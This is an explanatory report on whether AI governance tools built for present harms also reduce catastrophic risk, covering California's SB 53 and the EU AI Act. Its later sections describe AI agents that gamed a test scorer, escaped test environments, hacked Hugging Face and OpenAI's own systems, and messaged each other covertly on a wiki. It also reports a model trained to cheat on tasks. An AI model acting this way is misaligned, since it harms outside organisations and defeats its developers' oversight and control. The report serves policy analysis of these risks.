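# Whether governance tools built for present AI harms also reduce catastrophic risk

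## What are the tools, and what would count as reducing catastrophic risk?

AI governance consists of the laws, official procedures and company practices meant to limit the damage that artificial intelligence does. Most of it is recent. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The bills cover problems as different as faked videos, software that makes discriminatory decisions, and AI systems that escape human control.

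Present harm is damage that AI systems already cause to people, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, or self-harm after unsafe advice. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass deaths, enormous economic loss, or an irreversible loss of human control. Lawmakers designed most existing tools to address present harm. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the same tools also lower catastrophic risk, and some doubt that catastrophic risk should drive policy at all.

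### The tools

An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an AI system or its maker against a stated standard, done by someone other than the team that built the system. The idea comes from financial auditing. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, links the rise of specialist audit firms to a 2021 New York City law that requires yearly independent audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors of these tools typically check whether a tool favours one sex or race and, if it does, whether a legitimate factor such as experience explains the gap.

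An impact assessment is a document, usually written before a system goes into use, that lists whom the system could harm, how badly, and what its owner will do about it. The practice comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Canada's federal departments now complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using software to make or help make administrative decisions about people.

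Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong or nearly has. The usual model is aviation, where American pilots and air traffic controllers have since 1976 sent confidential reports to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Many of these reports describe near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a pilot misreading an altitude instruction and correcting the mistake in time.

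Transparency duties require a company to publish information it might otherwise keep private, or to give that information to an authority. Securities law has worked this way since the 1930s. An everyday AI example is California's AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of generative systems to support digital watermarks and records of a file's origin.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts developed much of it case by case, in disputes over accidents and defective goods, long before software existed. Families are now suing chatbot companies, alleging that their products contributed to teenagers' suicides. Curl and Rozenshtein treat liability as both response and prevention, because damages compensate victims and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to take care.

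Privacy and consumer-protection enforcement targets companies that misuse personal data or mislead customers. The main American enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission, founded in 1914, but private plaintiffs can also sue under some of these laws. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI built its database by copying billions of images from the internet, and a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and similar laws elsewhere ended in a $50 million settlement.

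Risk-tiered laws sort AI systems by how dangerous their use is and impose heavier duties on the higher tiers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which grew out of EU product-safety law, has four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. It bans practices in the top tier. Hiring software generally counts as high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, use suitable data and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose large-scale dangers it calls systemic risk.

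### Frontier models and the routes to catastrophe

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually rely on the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's threshold for models that may pose systemic risk is 10^25 operations, and California's threshold for frontier models is 10^26.

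The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make these models. After collecting and cleaning data, a developer runs pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The developer adds software around the model, such as filters and web access, and finally releases the result. The development stage is everything before that release, including training, testing and use inside the company. Outsiders know especially little about internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of a model, for instance to write code or do research, whether or not the public can use it.

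One way a frontier model could lead to catastrophe is through misuse. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, had a list of four potential pandemic pathogens and protocols for making them. The exercise tested access to information, but not whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks, because criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

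Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's instructions or containment and the developer fails to stop it in time. It can happen without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and they judged from evidence up to December 2025 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for it. Within months, an event occurred that fits the wider definition. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that models under test at OpenAI had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate consequences were limited, but the event matters for governance because the danger arose during the developer's own testing, with no customer involved.

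Catastrophe could also come from the failure of systems that many people depend on. If hospitals and banks all build on a few frontier models, one flaw can affect them all at once. AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) may fail in the same way at the same time if they share an underlying model. There is still little evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

### California's legal definition

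California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, includes a legal definition of catastrophic risk. It made California the first state with a statute specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law mostly requires disclosure, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its approach "very light-touch" in an analysis of the bill.

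The definition itself is exacting. Under the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a frontier developer's developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The model must contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

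- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

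The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as using it, whereas many product rules do not reach the development stage. But it is narrower than the ordinary idea of a catastrophe in other ways. A lending model that cost borrowers a billion dollars over ten years would fail the single-incident test. A plain malfunction that killed hundreds of hospital patients would probably not qualify either, unless the model had also escaped control or done something on the list. The thresholds, however, are fairly low. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even with no deaths, so the same legal term covers both a bad industrial accident and a pandemic.

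### How a typical present harm differs from a typical catastrophe

In a well-known example of the first, Amazon found in 2015 that an experimental hiring system was screening out women. The system had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and Amazon decided against using it to automate hiring. We can compare a hypothetical employer's use of such a tool with a frontier model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen.

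| Feature | Biased hiring tool | Model that helps make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Each hiring round produces many decisions to compare | It may never have happened, and once could be enough |
| Identifiable victims | Rejected applicants, whose names are on file | Nobody in particular beforehand, possibly millions afterwards |
| Reversibility | The employer can drop the tool, reconsider applicants and pay compensation | Nobody can undo deaths, and a spreading disease is hard to stop |
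| Stage at which it arises | The bias enters in training but hurts people once an employer uses the tool | The dangerous ability exists from training on, so theft or misuse by an insider can come before release |
| Could the wrongdoer pay? | Usually | Probably only a small part |

Frequency matters because most regulators learn from repetition. Someone checking a hiring tool can count how many men and women it passed and have an answer in days. Rare disasters give regulators little to learn from. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over ten years, that is about 90 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and about 99 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent. A tenfold difference in risk therefore barely changes the chance of a decade without a catastrophe, so a regulator who sees such a decade cannot tell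 which risk the public faces.

Rules that apply after harm occurs let a government see what went wrong and adjust. Preventive rules rest on guesses about what will go wrong, and for a technology with as many uses as AI, they can easily forbid too much. Curl and Rozenshtein nonetheless find prevention more valuable where harm is difficult or impossible to undo. Prevention also makes more sense where harm happens quickly, because an attack on critical infrastructure may be over before any remedy arrives.

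Clearview's $50 million settlement is one twentieth of the $1 billion in property damage at which SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic. That threshold is twice the $500 million in yearly revenue above which the statute treats a frontier developer as large. The richest developers could pay $1 billion, but no company could pay for another COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost the world economy trillions of dollars. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Liability gives such a defendant less reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for.

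Real cases do not always fit one column. A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot is a present harm, but it is as irreversible as a death in a pandemic. Rejected applicants often never learn that software played a part in the decision, so "identifiable" may mean identifiable only to someone with access to the employer's files. Amazon discovered its biased system internally, which shows that present harms can also be found before anyone relies on a product.

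### Four questions and three ways of helping

A tool reduces catastrophic risk if a catastrophe is less likely, or smaller, with the tool in place than without it. Nobody can measure that directly for an event that has not happened. It is possible, though, to ask whether the tool could do the work:

1. Does the tool apply to the dangerous conduct? New York City's audit law covers hiring tools and has no bearing on a model in training at a frontier developer.
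2. Would it reveal the danger in time? That means while someone can still prevent the harm or contain it, which for a pathogen may be before the model leaves the company.
3. Could it make the developer act? Knowing about a danger does not by itself delay a release. Something has to make delay the better choice, such as a fine, a court order or the loss of customers.
4. Does it still work when the harm is rare and irreversible? A tool that improves through complaints and repeated lawsuits may have nothing to learn from until too late.

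Few tools do well on all four. Audits and incident reports mostly reveal danger, while liability and fines mostly push the developer to act, so a tool that is weak alone may still be useful alongside others. A tool can also do harm by reassuring people. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill on frontier AI, in 2024, he warned that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That worry applies at least as much to a hiring audit or a privacy certificate that people mistake for proof that a model is safe.

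Some tools help as they stand. If a privacy authority forces a developer to secure its servers, the same measures may protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Other tools would help only if amended. For example, a law that makes companies report malfunctions in products on the market could be extended to cover near misses in internal testing. The reporting office and its forms would already exist, but the benefit depends on legislators making the change before a disaster.

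Finally, a tool can reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, by building skills and powers that a regulator later uses against a larger danger. New York's hiring law produced audits of hiring software and also gave people a reason to set up audit firms. Their staff learn how to get access to a reluctant company's systems, stay independent of a paying client, and write findings that an outsider can check. They don't learn virology by comparing the pass rates of men and women, so a frontier regulator would have to hire that expertise elsewhere. These skills and powers take years to build, and they don't reduce catastrophic risk until someone has both the authority and the technical knowledge to use them on a frontier developer.

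## Why might one set of tools serve both purposes, and why might it not?

Some organisations that worry mainly about catastrophe have endorsed tools that others proposed for present harms. In its one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* (2023), for example, the Center for AI Safety backed legal liability for developers, closer regulatory scrutiny of how they build their systems, and human oversight of automated decisions. It took the first two from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, and the third from the EU's draft AI Act.

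The page justifies each measure in two ways. Liability would compensate victims of misinformation or biased algorithms and encourage caution. Checks on training data could reduce bias and might also prevent harm from badly specified goals. A human overseer could overturn an unfair decision about a person or switch off a hazardous system.

Arguments like this one combine three claims:

- The harms share causes, because the same failings inside companies lead to both.
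- The harms share remedies, because one legal duty can reduce both.
- The remedies share political support, because people with different worries will back the same law.

Present harms and catastrophic risks can share a remedy even if they have nothing else in common. For example, legal protection for whistleblowers could help workers expose both a biased product and a concealed security breach. Shared political support doesn't guarantee a shared remedy, though, because a broad coalition can pass a law that does nothing for half its members.

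### Shared causes

If AI accidents come mostly from careless engineering and poor supervision, and frontier developers are prone to the same faults, ordinary safety engineering should reduce catastrophic risk too. Raji and Dobbe (2024) offer evidence for the first premise in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They compared a well-known list of technical safety problems with real failures and found that the official explanations rarely blamed a technical malfunction alone.

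In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and it blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the car's software could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too much.

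Raji and Dobbe do not claim that better engineering practice would prevent a pandemic, but other work brings the approach closer to catastrophic risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from a system safety perspective. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies an established accident-analysis method to AI, treating people, organisations and machines as one control structure to find where control could fail.

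The attack on Hugging Face gives the claim some support. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Security professionals have largely blamed a failure to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known control methods would have prevented the attack.

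That diagnosis may not hold for more capable models, because Kapoor and Narayanan also regard the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem. Safety engineering, as Raji and Dobbe propose it, builds up safeguards from real cases, but there has been no AI-enabled pandemic to study. Some dangers are also harder to recognise than the risk of a car hitting a pedestrian, which Uber knew about. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a frontier developer may not know that its new model can help someone design a weapon.

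### Shared remedies

One remedy can address two harms that have different causes. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) proposes extending familiar governance tools to cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. The Institute published it three weeks after calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments.

Under its proposals, independent auditors would check general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of computing power, and any system likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. They would test for unethical behaviour and for possible use as a weapon, and developers would need a certificate before deploying a system. A national agency would require impact assessments, which for a biomedical system would cover whether it could create new pathogens. Agencies would also keep records of incidents, such as a wrongful arrest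 after a facial recognition error. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove carelessness.

At least two of the Institute's seven recommendations are much less useful against present harms. The Institute wanted governments to make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment, and to prevent and track leaks of AI models. Neither would do much for someone treated unfairly by a credit-scoring system.

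Human oversight may require different work for present harms than for catastrophic risks. A caseworker can review a refused benefit claim and reverse it. But in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), a paper on preparing for rare AI disasters, the legal scholar Kolt doubts that human oversight can keep up with fast, large-scale systems and recommends investing in automated auditing. A company might satisfy a rule written for benefit decisions by giving an employee an override button, and still be unable to stop hundreds of AI agents in time.

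People who support the same remedy for different reasons can also want different versions of it. The Center for AI Safety favors oversight of training data partly because it would slow research on AI capabilities. Someone who only wants fairer hiring software might reasonably prefer a check that takes only a day.

### Shared political support

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) make the political case. They borrow a legal idea, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. It suits parties who face an urgent practical problem but cannot settle their underlying disagreement soon. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

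Stix and Maas draw their evidence from earlier technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to shared policy goals, and their influence prepared the way for the 1972 treaty on those systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to promote responsible development. A few cases cannot prove that unity brought success, but it is plausible, as they suggest, that officials may come to see a divided field as competing interest groups.

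Stix and Maas propose cooperation on military uses of AI, disinformation, norms for publishing risky research, and technologies that let authorities watch and steer people. Such technologies already threaten privacy and autonomy, and they also concern people who fear that a future generation could use AI to lock in its values indefinitely.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out what it depended on. It may also cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. In the worst case, the parties agree only on words, such as a call for "responsible AI development", without committing to anything specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

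Even real agreement on policy may not lead to action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan observed that both sides of the debate about catastrophe support transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety research, but they had seen no concrete federal action on any of these. They blamed a policymaking process that gives people too many chances to block a measure.

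### The case for rules made for frontier models

Kolt objects that rules designed to protect individual consumers miss harm to society as a whole. Competition pushes developers to release more capable systems, and they do not bear the losses when damage is spread across society. Regulation would have to give them a reason to prevent such damage, but the American and European proposals Kolt examined mainly targeted immediate risks. They largely neglected accidents with general-purpose systems, malicious use, and gradual damage to political institutions.

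The draft AI Act had some striking gaps. A provider of a general-purpose system could escape the high-risk rules by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. The duty to report serious incidents did not apply to such systems, and the draft exempted AI developed for scientific research altogether. Kolt proposes five principles of what the article calls algorithmic preparedness:

1. Anticipate and reduce large-scale harm to society.
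2. Use a varied portfolio of regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail together.
3. Make regulation scalable, so that it still works as AI systems grow in number and complexity.
4. Keep exploring and evaluating new strategies.
5. Give more weight to worst-case outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

Lawmakers have since adopted part of this in California's SB 53 and in the EU's rules on systemic risk, which include a duty to report incidents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies key limitations in that duty, and warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose. The fifth principle is harder to write into law because nobody has reliable figures for a disaster that has never happened.

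Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including Kolt and employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, call for rules specific to frontier models. They argue that models can have unexpected capabilities, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and that models can spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards. If all this is true, a regulator that waits for a harmful product to appear will probably act too late.

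They therefore want a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that let governments see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcement, possibly licences. The standards would include risk assessments before deployment and scrutiny by outside experts. Developers of frontier models would also need to follow stricter practices, such as assessing risk before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations.

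The proposal from Anderljung and colleagues uses familiar tools (assessment, outside scrutiny and disclosure) but changes who must comply, when the duty begins and what the assessor looks for. They present it as a complement to urgent work on current harms. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point using aviation, where separate rules cover the approval of new aircraft, their maintenance and the people who fly them. Under such an arrangement, a hiring audit would not need to detect weapons risks, because a separate rule would cover them.

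Licensing is the most contested part. It could reduce competition and leave many products dependent on a few models, so attackers who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product built on that model. Sceptics of frontier-specific rules emphasise this danger.

### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that such technologies transform society over decades and that people can stay in control of them. They also argue that a model lacks the context needed to identify misuse, since the same persuasive email could be used to market a product or to phish for passwords. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use the model's output. Examples are email filters, better-protected infrastructure and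 controls on dangerous biological materials.

They call their overall aim resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks, including unpredicted ones. They reject most attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as requiring licences to build it or banning freely downloadable models.

This position favours some governance tools over others. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency duties, reporting of adverse events and whistleblower protection whatever AI turns out to be. They think liability suits AI better than precautionary rules do, but courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage development. Impact assessments look weaker on this view because risks are hard to identify before deployment. They also criticise laws that label a whole field, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk, since the label covers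 both automated rejections and software that only reads scanned text.

A review in Jotwell points out that the argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes, so it gives little support to opponents of those laws. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the historical comparison, arguing that gradual early effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The reply still says the policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent.

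The incidents of 2026 exposed a different weakness. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor located AI's risks mainly in deployment and expected unreliable systems to fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted them with important decisions. But at OpenAI, the damage occurred during testing. In their September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how these companies govern themselves. Such standards can apply before release, which brings their position closer to that of Anderljung and colleagues.

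Kapoor and Narayanan have kept much of the original framework. They take the escaped agents as evidence that dangers will emerge gradually, because the agents attracted wide publicity while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. That is more reassuring about cyberattacks than about pathogens, where the first visible event could itself be a disaster. Klonick (2026), writing about the same breach in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worries that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

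### False assurance, scarce regulators and learning by doing

Compliance itself can create the false sense of security that Newsom warned of, because the procedure a company has followed may have little to do with the danger. An inspector who checked only whether Uber had a way to monitor its operators would have passed the company. Under the draft AI Act that Kolt criticised, a developer could have ended its duties with a line in the manual. After such a result, even the company's own managers may stop asking questions.

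Regulators also have limited staff, and an office that works through complaints will spend its time on present harms. Kolt describes a large and growing gap between the resources devoted to developing technology and those devoted to governing it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's phrase "procedure fetish" for the excessive caution that makes agencies perform badly and lose legitimacy. More paperwork could leave a weak agency with less time for the few companies where a mistake would matter most. Rules for frontier models carry the same risk because enforcing them takes scarce technical staff.

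Supporters of shared tools can answer that regulators get better at the job by doing it. Kolt explains the drawback of waiting through the Collingridge dilemma: early in a technology's life nobody can predict its social consequences, and once they are obvious the technology is hard to control. Stix and Maas call existing rules "second-best tools", but think using them is often better than waiting for new policies.

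However, a regulator learns little from practice unless it finds out when it was wrong. Bias audits can provide that feedback every year, but for catastrophic risk a regulator needs feedback before the catastrophe happens. Kolt suggests an experiment in which a regulator would pay people who find vulnerabilities in high-risk AI systems, randomly assigning them to groups with different rewards to see which reward brings in the best safety information. The regulator would then plant vulnerabilities in several systems and see whether anyone found them. This would show how well the scheme detects known kinds of fault without waiting for an accident, although the regulator could not plant kinds of fault it had not thought of.

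## Do rules written for products reach dangers that arise before release?

Most product law applies only once somebody sells or uses the product, so it cannot reduce dangers that arise earlier. Lawmakers have good reasons to start there. Before a sale, the manufacturer can still change the design, so an inspector might be checking something that no customer will ever own. After the sale, the product belongs to people who often cannot judge whether it is safe. If a prototype toaster catches fire in a laboratory, it mostly endangers the manufacturer's staff, whom workplace safety law already protects.

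The EU AI Act leaves out research and product development that happen before a system reaches the market or goes into use. One reason, according to the text of Recital 25 on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, is that the law should support innovation and respect freedom of science. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose.

Product rules assume that a product can't harm the public before its release. Even ordinary machines sometimes do, as when an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe. But Uber had to put that car on a public road before it could hit anyone, whereas a frontier model can do damage from inside a test environment if it gains access to the internet.

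### What can go wrong before release

A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them, and the stolen copy lacks the filters and monitoring that the developer puts around the public version. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by early April it had concluded its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Among other measures, it cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. A law that applies only from the first sale would not require such measures for an unreleased model.

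Testing creates a different danger. Developers often switch off the safeguards in customers' versions to find out the most a model can do, so the model under test may be more dangerous than anything on sale. Cybersecurity tests add to this danger because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times.

Training can also produce the inclination to cause harm. Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to satisfy a grader by breaking out of its test environment, attacking other organisations' systems and giving advice on making bioweapons. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment shows that a developer can create a serious problem long before there is a product to inspect, but it doesn't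 show how often this happens by accident, because the targets were simulated and the training mix was intentionally bad.

Internal deployment is the least visible of these dangers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and that a company may keep a model to itself permanently. Researchers worry most about companies using internal models for AI research. OpenAI has announced a goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If models design and train their successors, capabilities could grow very fast and people might become unable to understand or control the result. A flaw could pass from one model to the next before anyone outside the company knew that either model existed.

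### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 is the best-documented case of a model doing harm before release. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and had removed the safeguards that would normally stop a model from attempting such attacks. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, and a more capable research prototype, which was the main driver of the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype.

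According to OpenAI's technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated that alert and decided that the evaluation could continue.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine that period, and they identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They had already found a way to answer the test without solving its problems as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automated scorer accept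 those answers.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and got into accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). That limited the damage, because many other companies build on those files.

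Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security data. The company shut the intruder out, reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

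Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI first wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against the company in November, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. Either way, OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack about a week after the attack peaked. Forlini points out that an attack on a bank or a hospital could have had worse consequences.

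On the day of the alert, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. They gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

OpenAI released its account in stages. After the July statement and its updates, staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how much the wording contributed. It shut down the prototype, encrypted it and withdrew researchers' access.

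The harm was small by California's definition of a catastrophe. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and there is no sign of losses near $1 billion. But because one of the models responsible was never going to be a product, product law is hard to apply to the incident.

### The incidents that followed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that it was simulated, and Anthropic suspects they explained away evidence that it was real.

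On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In the Mythos case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Irregular, a private testing firm, found a simpler failure in which, according to OpenAI, one of OpenAI's models attacked a real website after mistaking it for part of the simulated exercise. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

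Some of the later discoveries came from outsiders. In September a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had been posting messages to one another on an obscure German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. Within days the researchers linked agents to 12 more websites. Fortune (2026) described those agents only as seemingly OpenAI's, so the attribution is less certain than in the Hugging Face case. In a statement quoted by CTech, OpenAI conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand".

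The largest number comes from California's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to, or attacked, foreign government databases holding health information, and that the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims yet. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was, since a brief escape that harmed nobody could count the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

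OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. In a statement reproduced in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it points to its technical report, the independent review it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. It also objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The reports from Anthropic and Meta support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they do not rebut the complaint's narrower charge that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

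### When the EU AI Act starts to apply

The two models in the Hugging Face attack are a useful test of the EU's rules because only one became a product. The provisions discussed here are from the AI Act as adopted in 2024, before the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026.

The Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and an AI system, such as a chatbot or hiring tool built on one. A model comes under the Act through "placing on the market", which means making it available on the EU market for the first time. A system can also come under the Act through "putting into service". Under the definitions in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), this includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU, for the purpose the provider intended. A company can therefore come under the Act without selling a system to anyone, but the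 definition of "putting into service" does not mention a model on its own.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if it is made available through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service. It also counts a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that helped run a public chatbot could therefore count.

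Two exclusions take research and testing out of the law. One of them, Article 2(8), exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. On its face, this covers the prototype's ExploitGym run. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not include an accidental escape. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the exclusion would cover only tests that came before its release in the EU.

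Article 2(6) has no time limit. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI's description of an internal-only research prototype fits that wording well. But if a company's engineers also used such a model to write code for its commercial products, research would no longer be its sole purpose. It is also debatable whether a company's work on its next product counts as scientific research.

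Recital 97 would exempt a company's own model from the duties on models if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this to mean that the exemption is not available for such models. If a developer builds one into an internal coding assistant and puts the assistant into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

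The same recital, in a passage that Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. So it helps with an unreleased model that has become an everyday tool inside the company, but much less with one still in testing. Recitals also guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties on their own, so a company could argue that the articles do not go as far.

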